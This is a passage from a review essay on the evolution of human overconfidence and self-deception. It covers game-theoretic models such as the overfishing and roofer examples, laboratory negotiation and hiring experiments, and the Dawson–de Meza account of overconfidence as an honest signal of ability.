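In both cases an agent does better with the bias, whether or not the other agent has it. Once everyone has it, each fisher catches 0.08 instead of 0.111 because they overfish the lake, while each stallholder earns 2 instead of 1. Accurate stallholders advertise too little for their common good because neither considers the customers she brings to the other, and overconfidence happens to correct this.

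Heifetz and colleagues also show that the population will reach this bias from any starting mixture that contains the whole range of biases, provided that biases with higher real payoffs always spread faster. Suppose the fishers' biases range from −0.2 to 0.6. The best bias against a rival with bias σ is (1 − σ)/4, which is always between 0.1 and 0.3. Any bias below 0.1, including zero, therefore does worse than 0.1 against every rival, and any bias above 0.3 does worse than 0.3, so both groups die out. Once only biases from 0.1 to 0.3 remain, those outside 0.175 to 0.225 die out for the same reason, and so on until only 0.2 is left.

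Nothing in this process corrects the fishers' beliefs, although each could notice that she catches less than she expects. Heifetz and colleagues argue that people who fail to learn from such evidence gain a strategic advantage, and offer this to explain why people cling to mistaken beliefs. In a population with a bias of 0.2, a fisher who learned the truth would see her catch fall from 0.08 to 0.071, but only because her rival would notice the change and work more. If her rival didn't notice, her catch would rise to 0.09.

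### When rivals cannot see the bias

The model therefore depends on rivals being able to see the bias, at least some of the time. If they never can, they decide how much to work from what they expect of fishers in general, so a fisher's bias doesn't influence them and her overwork only reduces her own catch. A lone fisher with a bias of 0.2 among unbiased ones would then catch 0.101, while the others catch 0.111.

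Heifetz and colleagues also analyse the cases in between. If the bias is hidden in a fraction ρ of encounters and fully visible in the rest, the stable bias is

τ = 2(1 − ρ)*b*²α/(8 + 4*b* − 2*b*² − ρ*b*³).

For the two fishers, this gives 0.2 when the bias is always visible, 0.105 when it is hidden half the time, 0.022 when it is hidden nine times in ten, and zero when it is always hidden. The same formula applies if the bias is always visible but the other agent's effort makes no difference in a fraction ρ of cases. A belief that intimidates rivals helps a fisher less if she has the lake to herself half the time.

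Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied a much wider range of preferences in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They found that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs, meaning that no one could get a higher real payoff by acting differently while the others carried on as before. Otherwise, a newcomer who maximised her real payoff could invade, because the others would not know to treat her differently. In the only such equilibrium for the two fishers, each works 1/3, as unbiased fishers do.

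Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that even rare observations of a rival's preferences can destabilize such an equilibrium if each observation reveals them completely. In reply, Pardo's (2017) *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* showed that the equilibrium remains stable when observations reveal almost nothing, however frequent they are, provided that anyone who departed from it would do strictly worse. A vague impression of confidence at every meeting may therefore have less effect than an occasional unmistakable sign.

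But rivals may not need to see the belief itself. Heifetz and colleagues point out that people who meet repeatedly can reach the same outcome if each responds to what the other did last time. If an overconfident fisher starts by working 0.433, her rival replies with 0.283, she increases to 0.458, and within a few rounds they are close to 0.467 and 0.267. This makes the visibility condition easier to meet, but it weakens the case for a false belief, because a patient fisher who knew the truth could also overwork for a few days until her rival cut back, and then keep overworking so that he didn't increase his work again.

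Bluffing raises a similar problem, since a fisher would do better still if she could look overconfident and yet judge the lake correctly. If there were no penalty for looking overconfident, everyone would do it and rivals would ignore it. Heifetz and colleagues therefore suppose that a fisher can display a bias *m* that differs from her real bias τ, but that this reduces her payoff by *c*(*m* − τ)². Following the economist Robert Frank, they suggest that emotions such as embarrassment show automatically, and that someone who could suppress these reactions might also react more slowly to danger. With *c* = 1, the two fishers evolve a real bias of 0.163 but display 0.204. They are overconfident and also bluff, although rivals learn how much real bias usually lies behind a given display. As *c* falls, the real bias shrinks towards zero, so the model gives a reason for sincere overconfidence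 only where faking it substantially reduces the payoff.

### Other dispositions with the same effect

A fisher's disposition need not be a false belief, even if rivals see it perfectly. Her perceived payoff is the real one plus τ*x*, so a fisher who judged her catch correctly but got extra enjoyment worth τ from each hour on the water would make the same choices. Heifetz and colleagues also apply their method to a different disposition, concern for the other person's payoff, while keeping the real payoffs the same. For moderate values of *b*, mild spite evolves when efforts harm each other and mild altruism when they help. In a companion paper, they show that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distorted preference, some amount of distortion benefits the individual. This explains why selection may favour something other than the accurate pursuit of one's own payoff, but not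 why it would favour overconfidence in particular.

Restricting the model to one kind of disposition at a time also keeps the overfishing outcome stable. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that if evolution can produce any preference and rivals can see it, a stable population must be efficient. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* cites this result as an objection to models with a narrower set of preferences. Mutants can invade an inefficient population by using a "secret handshake", cooperating with one another and treating everyone else as the existing population does. On the lake, two such invaders would each work 0.25 and catch 0.125, well above the 0.08 that overconfident fishers get from one another. A simple tendency to overrate oneself cannot produce this behaviour, because it does not distinguish one partner from another.

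The model also pairs people at random, but people often choose whom to deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete without this choice. The payoffs above suggest why it could matter. An unbiased stallholder earns 1.78 beside an overconfident neighbour and only 1 beside an unbiased one, so she has reason to seek out overconfident neighbours, while an unbiased fisher has reason to avoid them.

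### Confident negotiators

In *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021) used a laboratory negotiation to test whether confidence benefits its holder at the expense of the pair. They recruited 298 people in France, mainly students, and paired those with similar scores on a short quiz. Both members of each pair then answered 30 general-knowledge questions, and their correct answers added to a joint prize. The experimenters multiplied the prize by a random factor so that nobody could work out their partner's score from it.

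Each participant then privately saw a ball drawn from one of two virtual urns. The better performer in each pair drew from an urn with 15 green balls and five red, and the worse performer from one with five green and 15 red. A green ball was therefore good but fallible evidence of having done better. Among the better performers, and among the worse, chance determined who saw a green ball, so the experimenters could separate the effect of confidence from the effects of ability and personality.

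The pair had to agree on who would get 70% of the prize and who would get 30%. Each first claimed a share and sent a message to justify the claim. If both wanted the larger share, they had three minutes to argue by text, without revealing the colour of their balls. After that, the prize shrank steadily until one of them gave in or it reached zero after 30 seconds. About 43% of pairs agreed only while the prize was shrinking, and 15% never agreed and got nothing.

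| Own ball | Partner's ball | Average percentage of the original prize | Average percentage of the final prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 27.0% | 50.0% |
| Green | Red | 44.5% | 55.3% |
| Red | Green | 35.9% | 44.7% |
| Red | Red | 39.2% | 50.0% |

When only one partner saw a green ball, that partner got more, and the pair kept about 80% of the original prize. When both saw green, the pair kept only 54%. Soldà and colleagues estimate that each increase of 10 percentage points in a pair's combined confidence reduced the share of the prize they kept by about 4 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 7.4 points, and only 23 of the 149 pairs had two green balls.

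Participants who were surer of having done better also wrote more assertive claims and more often said that they deserved the larger share. Their confidence could be justified, since a green ball gave them a real reason for it. The experiment measures how confidence affects a negotiation, but does not test whether people overrate themselves in order to negotiate better. Its rules also made conflict likely, because the partners could not split the prize equally and delay destroyed it.

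Soldà and colleagues argue that overconfidence persists because people care about doing better than others, and evolution can favour traits that bring relative success even if they reduce absolute success. A confident participant did better relative to the partner whatever the partner believed, but confidence increased the participant's own payoff only when the partner was unconfident. When the partner was confident, participants who saw red got 35.9% of the original prize, and those who saw green got 27.0%.

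This is the Hawk–Dove pattern. If the averages in the table were payoffs in a large population with random pairing, the population would settle at about 37% confident negotiators. The figure is only illustrative, since the raw averages also reflect differences in performance. In such a population, a negotiator gains nothing from leaving her partner worse off, because her success depends on how her payoff compares with everyone else's. Beating the partner would matter more in a small group, or if the two were competing for the same promotion.

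## Self-deception as an aid to persuasion: a simulation and a hiring experiment

In the Heifetz–Shannon–Spiegel model, sincere overconfidence has an advantage over bluffing only if confidence is hard to fake. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers had already suggested why faking it might be hard, first in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and later in work with the psychologist William von Hippel. A bluffer has to keep two versions of the facts in mind, the one he believes and the one he wants others to believe. The effort may slow him down, and the stress may show in his face or voice. Someone who believes his own exaggeration has nothing to hide. If listeners notice the difference, selection could favour self-deception because it makes people better at deceiving others.

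Suppose the roofer who is 70% sure of the cause tells the homeowner he is 95% sure, but she notices his unease and calls someone else. If he had talked himself into being 95% sure, he might have said it calmly and got the job, but he would then have arrived without the materials for the second most likely cause. Trivers's hypothesis combines several claims about such cases, and they need different kinds of evidence.

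| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Bluffing shows. | Receivers who hear the same number from honest senders and from bluffers trust the bluffers less. |
| Belief persuades. | When chance makes some senders more confident than others of equal ability, receivers rate the confident ones higher, even if all of them say the same thing. |
| An audience raises belief. | People who expect to have to persuade someone have higher private confidence than people who do not, on a measure that rewards honesty. |
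| The belief pays for itself. | Senders gain more by persuading others than they lose by acting on a false belief. |

The hypothesis could be true even if having an audience didn't change how highly people rate themselves, since selection might have made people overconfident all the time. But if people do rate themselves more highly when they have someone to persuade, other accounts of overconfidence have trouble explaining it. People who overrate themselves because it feels good, or because they are guessing sensibly from poor information, should do so with or without an audience.

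### Bluffing and overconfidence in a simulation

Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, simulated a population in which both traits can evolve. The players sit on a network and compete only with their neighbours. Each player has a fixed ability γ, a level of overconfidence α and a level of bluffing β, all of which start at random values between 0 and 1. It believes that its ability is γ + α, while its neighbours see an ability of γ + β. Player *i* claims a resource against player *j* if

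γ<sub>*i*</sub> + α<sub>*i*</sub> > γ<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub> − δ.

The number δ is the same for every player. A positive δ makes all players bolder, as if each subtracted δ from its rival's displayed ability. The payoffs are the same as in the Johnson–Fowler model.

A player's display depends on its ability and its bluff but not on its belief, so a player that believes its own exaggeration looks no more convincing than one that does not. The simulation therefore leaves out the giveaway signs on which Trivers's hypothesis depends. Overconfidence can still be useful because it can offset a rival's bluff. For example, when δ is zero, a player with ability 0.6 might meet a rival with ability 0.5 who bluffs by 0.3 and so appears to have 0.8. If the player judges itself correctly, it walks away from a weaker rival. With an overconfidence of 0.3, it thinks it has 0.9 and claims, and the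 rival withdraws if it judges its own ability correctly.

In each step, the program picks a player and one of its neighbours at random and adds up what each has earned against all its own neighbours. If the neighbour has earned more, the player tends to copy the neighbour's overconfidence, bluffing or both. A player that loses a fight has had to reveal its real ability, and with probability *p* the program then cuts the player's overconfidence and bluffing to the lowest levels in the population. This sanction represents a loss of reputation and, unlike an attack on a cheating animal, does not reduce the player's payoff.

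Without sanctions, bluffing and overconfidence both rise. Low levels of bluffing disappear first, and among the remaining heavy bluffers, the more overconfident ones do better, until every player has the same high levels of both traits. Sanctions reduce both traits and keep any one combination from taking over. In a run where punishment was certain and δ = 1, almost half the players suffered the sanction early on. Later, players with little of either trait coexisted with players who bluffed heavily but were only moderately overconfident.

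On every type of network, bluffing settled at a higher level than overconfidence. It also resisted sanctions better. Under the harshest ones, overconfidence almost vanished whatever the prize and however many neighbours each player had. Bluffing fell sharply only when players had four neighbours and the prize was large relative to the cost of a fight, and it held up better when they had eight or sixteen. (The paper's abstract has bluffing as the less resistant of the two, but its results and discussion show the reverse.)

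The claim rule explains the difference. Bluffing makes rivals withdraw, so it prevents the fights that would expose it. Overconfidence makes a player claim more often, which leads to fights, some of which it loses. Adding together the conditions under which two players both claim shows that they can fight only if

α<sub>*i*</sub> + α<sub>*j*</sub> + 2δ > β<sub>*i*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub>.

When δ is zero, two players who each bluff more than they overrate themselves never fight, so neither can suffer a sanction. This is why δ made much more difference in the simulations than *p*, the probability of punishment, which has little effect if nobody challenges the bluffers. The ablest players seldom lose the fights they get into, which helps to explain why they ended up the most overconfident and bluffed the most.

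Li and colleagues call overconfidence a form of self-deception, but in their simulation it makes players harder to intimidate and does not help them persuade others. Players persuade by bluffing, which carries less risk of exposure. The simulation thus models a world in which beliefs never show, and Trivers's argument would not work in that world. Whether it works for people depends on what their listeners can detect.

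### The prospect of an interview

In *Deception and self-deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested whether people become more confident when they have someone to persuade. Their experiment in Munich had 288 participants, who spent ten minutes in anonymous groups of four solving 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. The two best scorers in each group earned €2, but nobody learned the results until the end. Half the participants, the contestants, were then told that they could earn €15 by convincing an "employer" in a short face-to-face interview that they were among the top two in their group. The other half would later play the employers but did not yet know about the interviews.

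All the participants then stated in private how likely they were to be in the top two. For each probability on a list, they chose between winning €3 with that probability and winning €3 if they were in the top two. The computer picked one probability at random and gave them the option they had chosen for it. Whatever her attitude to risk, someone who thinks her chance is 60% does best to choose the random draw when its probability is above 60% and to bet on herself otherwise. Honest answers therefore paid best, as they do under a proper scoring rule. The experimenters also stressed that no other participant would see the answers.

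The contestants' answers averaged 62.0%, against 57.8% in the control group. Accurate answers would have averaged 50%, since half the participants are in the top two of their group. Both groups were overconfident, and the prospect of an interview accounts for about a third of the contestants' excess over 50%.

On its own, this result is fragile. If the interview had no effect on belief, a difference this large would turn up by chance in about one experiment in twenty (*p* = 0.049). One person in the control group put the chance of being in the top two at 5%, and without that answer the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level. Schwardmann and van der Weele kept the answer. The person was outside the top two, and the researchers' hypothesis predicts that such realism will be rarer among people who have someone to persuade.

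A follow-up with 400 new participants makes the finding more credible. Those who knew about the interviews gave an average of 60.8%, and those who did not gave 54.4% (*p* = 0.006). Schwardmann and van der Weele pooled the two experiments and found a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 3 to 9 points. Both experiments took place in the same Munich laboratory, so they do not show that the effect holds elsewhere. *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) is about a later paper, not this one.

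The follow-up also tested whether people deceive themselves in order to persuade. After the interviews, participants bet on which contestants from the first experiment had succeeded. Two of these contestants had said the same thing and performed equally well, but one had a private confidence of 75% and the other 35%. The more a participant's bets favoured the confident contestant, the more the prospect of an interview had raised that participant's own confidence. For people who thought confidence made no difference, the estimated effect of this prospect was close to zero. This is the pattern we would expect if people do deceive themselves to persuade, but it was only marginally significant.

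In a 2017 working paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele tested several other motives. People who dislike lying might inflate their beliefs to avoid having to lie, and people who expect to exaggerate in the interview might want to look consistent to the experimenter. Neither group responded more strongly to the prospect of an interview. Assertive people were much more confident than unassertive people to begin with, but the prospect of an interview seemed to affect them less.

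The measure of belief may also be biased. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli found that people like to bet on doing well and dislike betting on doing badly. A participant who enjoys betting on herself will turn down some lotteries with better odds than her own estimate of success, so her answer will overstate her private confidence. This casts more doubt on the 12 points by which the contestants exceeded 50% than on the gap between the two groups, because both groups had the same chance to bet on themselves. It could explain the gap only if the prospect of an interview made that bet more attractive.

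### What the employers noticed

Confident people may also be better looking or more outgoing, so employers might prefer them for those traits rather than their confidence. To separate these effects, Schwardmann and van der Weele showed each contestant a coloured ball before the interviews, as the experimenters did in the negotiation study. A black ball was good news about the contestant's result and a red ball was bad news, and the colour was right three times in four. If employers rated contestants who saw black higher than those with the same result who saw red, the ball must have been the cause.

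Economists call such a ball an instrument because it randomly changes the suspected cause, here private confidence, and should affect the outcome in no other way. To rule out other effects, the experimenters let contestants say only one sentence, in which they filled in the probability that they were in the top two. The employer then had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and posture. Each employer saw four contestants, estimated each one's chance of being in the top two, and could win a €10 prize for accuracy. A contestant got the €15 if a randomly chosen employer had rated them among the best two of the four.

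Among contestants with the same result, those who saw a black ball received evaluations 5.65 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. From this, Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra percentage point of private confidence added 0.32 points to the evaluation, which implies that a black ball raised private confidence by about 18 percentage points. The estimate is based on the 384 interviews in which employers had no special training, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.07 to 0.57.

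Most of the effect of private confidence seems to have reached employers through something other than the number contestants stated, although the estimates are too imprecise to say exactly how much. Confident contestants also stated higher numbers, but when Schwardmann and van der Weele held the stated number constant, the effect of private confidence on the evaluation fell only from 0.32 to 0.29. They describe the verbal and non-verbal channels as about equally important, because an extra point in the stated number also added 0.28 points to the evaluation. That comparison understates the non-verbal channel, because an extra point of private confidence raised the stated number by only 0.26 points, which would add about 0.07 to the evaluation.

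This is the best evidence so far that believing a claim makes people better at persuading others of it, but the reason is less clear. The employers may have noticed signs of lying in the unconfident contestants, as Trivers's hypothesis requires, or they may have responded to a relaxed manner that had nothing to do with lying. Good news also cheers people up, and employers may rate cheerful contestants higher.

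A tutorial given to some employers could have helped to decide between these explanations. In a third of the sessions, employers spent three minutes learning about signs of lying, such as fidgeting, face-touching and fast breathing. If private confidence works by removing these signs, it should have mattered more to employers who knew what to look for, but it had no detectable effect on them. Trained employers' evaluations were 13.8 points higher for contestants who really were in the top two than for the rest. Untrained employers could not tell the two groups apart once private confidence was taken into account.

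Too few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball for anyone to separate the effects of confidence and ability. About 12 of the 48 contestants should have drawn one, but only seven did: two who saw black although they were outside the top two, and five who saw red although they were in the top two. Confidence and ability were therefore closely correlated. The results appear to show that the training taught employers to recognise ability and ignore confidence, which would be odd because the tutorial was about lying, but Schwardmann and van der Weele draw no conclusion from this part of the data.

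In the follow-up, half of the contestants learned about the interviews before they stated their private beliefs and half only afterwards. The first half did no better with the employers, although they should have been more confident and more persuasive. By the end of the interviews, the two halves were almost equally confident, probably because the second half had become more confident once they knew about the interviews. The results therefore show that an audience raises confidence and that confidence gained by luck makes people more persuasive, but not that confidence gained from having an audience does so too. If a point of confidence has the same effect whatever its source, the 4.2 points that contestants gained in the main experiment would have improved their evaluations by only about 1.3 points.

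### How people arrive at the belief

People might maintain a flattering belief by ignoring bad news. In a May 2016 draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele reported that contestants responded less to the coloured balls than the control group did. In their 2017 working paper, which includes sessions from October 2016, they found no meaningful difference.

Another way is to avoid bad news. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave 600 people an online test of 30 general-knowledge questions. Half of them then wrote a short essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores, with a bonus for the most accurate estimates. The other half made their estimates first and wrote their essays later. Before either task, some participants could pick ten of the questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly.

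Participants who had an essay to write picked questions of which they had got 79.7% right, compared with 67.4% for those who had an estimate to make. The essay writers' ten questions were a fair sample, since they had done equally well on the test as a whole, so the gap does not show that they were seeking praise. It arose because the estimators chose questions on which they had done about 12 points worse than usual, presumably because people who want to know their score check the answers they are unsure of. In a smaller replication with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay writers did pick flattering questions, on which they scored about 12 points better than on the whole test.

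The essay writers ended up more confident, but not always overconfident. Online, they underestimated their scores by 0.6 questions, while the people who estimated first underestimated theirs by 1.4. The task of persuading others thus made the writers' score estimates more accurate, although they overplaced themselves more, by 23 percentage points compared with 19. In the laboratory, essay writers overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions, while the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

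Soldà and colleagues expected the essay to have a larger effect on people who could choose their own feedback, but found no clear evidence of this. They also tested whether the added confidence made the essays more convincing. When they combined the online and laboratory results for people who chose their own feedback, each extra question a participant believed she had answered correctly raised the reviewers' guess of her score by 0.63. In the online data alone, the effect was not significant.

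The calculation uses the order of the tasks as its instrument, so it assumes that the order influenced the essays only through confidence. This assumption is much stronger than the one about the balls, because people who have just carefully estimated their own score may write a more modest essay for that reason alone. In the published version, Soldà and colleagues call the result only "suggestive evidence". The reviewers also read the essays without seeing the writers, so any advantage of belief must have come from what people wrote, not from signs of stress in their face or voice.

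### Students who overrate themselves

In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) studied 73 first-year students in tutorial groups at two London universities. Almost none had met before enrolling three weeks earlier. At the end of their first tutorial, the students privately predicted their own and each classmate's grade and rank on the next assignment, and earned £1 for every prediction that was exactly right. Lamba and Nityananda measured "self-deception" as the grade a student predicted for themselves minus their actual grade, and "deception" as the median grade classmates predicted for that student minus the same actual grade.

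Classmates tended to overrate students who overrated themselves and underrate students who underrated themselves. Among students with equal results, the correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. The comparison needs to hold results equal because both measures subtract the same grade, so a low mark on a bad day would raise both even if the student's predictions and her classmates' were unrelated. About six weeks later, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, so the students had not learned to discount one another's overconfidence or underconfidence as they became better acquainted.

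These correlations cannot show that believing in your own ability persuades others of it. A student who talks fluently in a tutorial may expect a good grade, and her classmates may expect one for her, because all of them have heard her talk. If fluency in discussion is a poor guide to written work, they will all be wrong without anyone having been deceived by anyone. In the first week, neither the students' predictions of their own grades nor their classmates' predictions correlated with their actual grades, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Trivers's. A student might also have picked up her opinion of herself from the way others responded to her in the tutorial. Lamba and Nityananda rule this out because students never saw one another's predictions, but students could still have inferred what their classmates thought of them from an hour's discussion.

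The students in the study also had no reason to persuade anyone. Their predictions were private, and a student gained nothing if her classmates expected her to do well. The sample was small and 85% female, and the tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier to reach significance in the expected direction. The study does add evidence that inflated self-ratings and inflated ratings by others occur together among people who meet every week, not only between strangers in a laboratory.

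### The cost of bluffing and the cost of believing

None of these studies directly tests Trivers's starting premise, that others can detect a bluff. The research on lie detection that Schwardmann and van der Weele review gives it only weak support, because most people do only slightly better than chance at spotting lies. If homeowners can hardly tell a bluffing roofer from a sincere one, the bluffer wins nearly as many jobs and still knows to bring the other materials. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that laboratory experiments may make lying too easy. Outside the laboratory, people try to deceive spouses, who know them well, and recruiters and loan officers, who have training and practice. This is plausible, but the sessions with trained employers, which were meant to test it, failed to do so.

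The prospect of an interview raised the contestants' private confidence by a few points, but most still told employers a higher number than they had given in private. The less confident they were, the more they exaggerated. Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel (2022), in *The Cocksure Conundrum*, argue that observers largely cannot tell overconfidence from justified confidence, because both produce the same firm opinions and calm bearing. That helps self-deceivers, but it would favour self-deception over bluffing only if observers found bluffing easier to recognise than self-deception. The Dawson–de Meza model addresses the separate problem of why observers do not simply discount all confidence.

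The studies also provide little evidence on whether the benefits of self-deception outweigh the harm to the person who holds the false belief. In the hiring experiment, a contestant stood to gain €15, and any loss from a misplaced evaluation fell on the employer, who could not check the test score in time. The false belief cost the contestant almost nothing. If every probability on the list was equally likely to come up, someone with a true chance of 50% who acted on a belief of 62% lost an average of about two cents. Outside the experiment, a roofer who makes the same mistake may have to redo a repair, and a hunter who overrates himself may be killed. If an experiment included losses of this kind, people might deceive themselves less, or only about claims they will not have to act on.

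The effect of selection would have depended on how these gains and losses balanced over many generations, in conditions that no experiment reproduces. Ronay and colleagues suggest that life in ancestral groups kept overconfidence in check, and that it thrives today because people move around more and are held less accountable for their mistakes. If so, self-deception is a good strategy for a job interview with a stranger. It would have persuaded fewer people in a small band whose members had hunted together for years, although on Trivers's account much of the selection for it should have taken place in such bands.

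## Overconfidence as an honest signal of ability: the Dawson–de Meza model

Trivers's hypothesis explains why a sincere exaggerator might be more convincing than a nervous bluffer, but not why anyone takes his sincerity as evidence of ability. A homeowner who has dealt with many roofers knows that they tend to overrate themselves, so she may be certain that this one means what he says and still doubt that he is right. If all roofers overrated themselves equally, she could subtract the usual amount, and the exaggeration would win none of them extra work. If the worst roofers thought as highly of themselves as the best, she could not use their confidence to judge their ability.

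Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, propose that overconfidence evolved to inform receivers rather than fool them. Their argument rests on two differences between people of high and low ability. High self-belief leads to bad decisions, but these harm able people less. Able people also gain more from being thought able. Their popular article *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* illustrates the first difference with two drivers who both rate themselves ten out of ten, a complete novice who will probably crash and a near-expert who probably won't. On the second, they argue that self-belief brings opportunities, but ability determines how much someone achieves with them.

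An able person can therefore sustain a higher opinion of herself than a less able one can, so receivers can learn something about ability from that opinion even when everyone's is inflated. In the University of Bath's account of the work, de Meza says that receivers discount what they see, "but unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated".

### An exaggeration that receivers can decode

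A small invented example, much simpler than any realistic model and not taken from Dawson and de Meza's paper, makes the logic exact. Let θ be a person's ability, with 0 the lowest in the population, and let *s* be her self-belief on the same scale. Her overstatement, *B*, is *s* − θ. Receivers can see her self-belief but not her ability. Her payoff is

perceived ability − (*s* − θ)²/2.

The second term is the harm from decisions based on a false belief. It is zero for someone who judges herself correctly, and it quadruples when the overstatement doubles.

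Suppose receivers begin by taking self-belief at face value. A small increase in self-belief then raises perceived ability by the same amount and the harm from bad decisions by *B* times that amount, where *B* is the person's overstatement. People therefore gain by overstating more until *B* reaches 1, where they have gained 1 in reputation and lost ½ through bad decisions. Once everyone overstates by 1, receivers learn to subtract 1. Most people would still lose by becoming accurate, because receivers would then underrate them. But the least able person can stop overstating without losing reputation, because receivers already rate her at the bottom. Receivers then have to discount low self-beliefs less than high ones, which changes the best self-belief for the people just above her, and so on up the scale.

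The process can stop only when receivers infer everyone's ability correctly and nobody gains by changing her self-belief. Suppose that self-belief rises by *S*′ for each extra unit of ability. Each extra unit of self-belief then raises perceived ability by 1/*S*′ and adds *B* to the harm, so the two balance when 1/*S*′ = *B*. Since self-belief is ability plus overstatement, *S*′ = 1 + *B*′, which gives

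*B*′ = 1/*B* − 1, with *B* = 0 at the lowest ability.

As ability θ increases, the overstatement *B* rises steeply at first, then levels off toward 1, without reaching it. The exact solution is θ = −*B* − ln(1 − *B*), and a receiver who sees a self-belief of *s* can calculate the person's ability as *s* − 1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>.

| True ability | Self-belief | Overstatement | Harm from bad decisions | Ability receivers infer | Payoff |
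|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 3 | 2.52 |

A person of ability 1 could pass for someone of ability 2 by raising her self-belief to 2.95. She would then overrate herself by 1.95, suffer harm of 1.90 and end up with 0.10 instead of 0.65. If she judged herself accurately, receivers would rate her at 0.37, which would be her whole payoff.

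In the model, everyone except the least able person is overconfident, but receivers still infer each person's ability correctly. A confidence report can therefore be badly miscalibrated and still be fully informative to someone who knows how to interpret it. The homeowner in the first section could read one roofer's "95%" as 70% because she knew his record. Here she only needs to know how self-belief relates to ability among roofers in general, although somebody must have learned this by comparing roofers' confidence with their results. A newcomer who takes roofers at their word will overrate nearly all of them.

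Receivers can infer ability exactly in this example because everyone has the same payoffs. If some people care more about their reputation than others, or recover more easily from mistakes, people of different ability will show the same self-belief. Receivers can then infer only the average ability of people with that self-belief.

### Does an honest signal have to be wasteful?

Dawson and de Meza base their approach on the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes it harder to escape from predators. Zahavi argued that this handicap makes the tail trustworthy, because a weak bird could not survive with it. Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which such signals were stable. In Grafen's model, a larger display is reliable if it harms a high-quality male proportionately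 less than a low-quality one, or benefits him more. The economist Michael Spence had already used much the same reasoning to explain how job applicants signal their ability through education.

Critics such as Szabolcs Számadó and Dustin Penn accept that signallers must face different trade-offs but deny that honest signallers must waste anything. In some later models, honest signallers lose nothing at equilibrium, even when sender and receiver have conflicting interests. Such signals stay honest because a low-quality individual would lose by sending the wrong one. The refund offer from the first section would cost a roofer nothing if he never misdiagnosed a leak, but it would still distinguish him from worse roofers. In 2019, Penn and Számadó wrote that there was still no empirical evidence that selection favours waste as such, and proposed that biologists abandon the handicap principle.

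The Dawson–de Meza argument does not depend on Zahavi's version of the handicap principle. Both of its conditions concern differences between people, and Grafen's model and its critics also rely on such differences. In the invented example, raising a self-belief of 2.95 further would do extra harm at a rate of 0.95 per unit to a person of ability 2 and 1.95 per unit to a person of ability 1. If a given self-belief did equal harm to everyone, the less able would have as much reason as the able to adopt a high one, and no amount of waste would keep the signal honest.

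The waste in the example has another source. As with the overconfident fishers, a slight exaggeration does almost no harm, so it is worthwhile for anyone whose reputation it improves. If some overconfidence were useful in its own right, as in the contests Johnson and Fowler modelled, the signal might work without any net loss. Overconfidence persists because of the reputation it brings, and it stays informative because the same self-belief would harm a less able person more. The University of Bath's statement that overconfidence persists "not despite its costs - but because of them" is therefore too strong.

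### Social signalling against two rival explanations

In *Overconfidence and Social Signalling*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) tested whether people overrate themselves to impress others, comparing this explanation with two alternatives. They used a large set of people's judgements of how they had done relative to others on two cognitive tests. Whether the resulting overconfidence is informative is a separate question.

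One alternative is that people reason correctly from limited evidence and say what they believe. Suppose that the better half of 100 drivers never crash and each of the others has a 40% chance of crashing in a given year. About 20 drivers will crash and 80 will not. Of those 80, 50 belong to the better half, so each of the 80 can correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half. Most people can therefore place themselves above average by reasoning correctly, but such reasoning can produce only certain patterns of judgement. Burks and colleagues found patterns in their data that it could not produce.

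The other explanation is that people protect a flattering self-image. If so, those who already think well of themselves should be less willing to learn more about their ability, since the information might damage that image. The data contradicted this prediction too. But personality traits strongly affected how people ranked themselves, in a pattern that fitted a desire to impress others.

These results favour the social explanation but only partly support Dawson and de Meza. Burks and colleagues say that a desire to send positive signals could produce biased judgement, strategic lying or both. The distinction is crucial to the Dawson–de Meza model, because someone who bluffs avoids the bad decisions that are supposed to keep the signal honest. The model therefore depends on Trivers's premise that sincere belief is hard to imitate.

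The model also requires the overconfident belief to persist after the audience has gone. A person who could think highly of herself during an interview and become realistic before her next decision would get the reputation without the bad decisions. Dawson and de Meza therefore describe overconfidence as "hardwired". But in Schwardmann and van der Weele's hiring experiment, people's private confidence rose when they learned that they would have to persuade an employer, so confidence responds at least partly to circumstances. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, also report experimental support for strategic concerns causing underconfidence as well as overconfidence, and a fixed tendency to overrate oneself would not explain the underconfidence.

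### Are abler people more overconfident?

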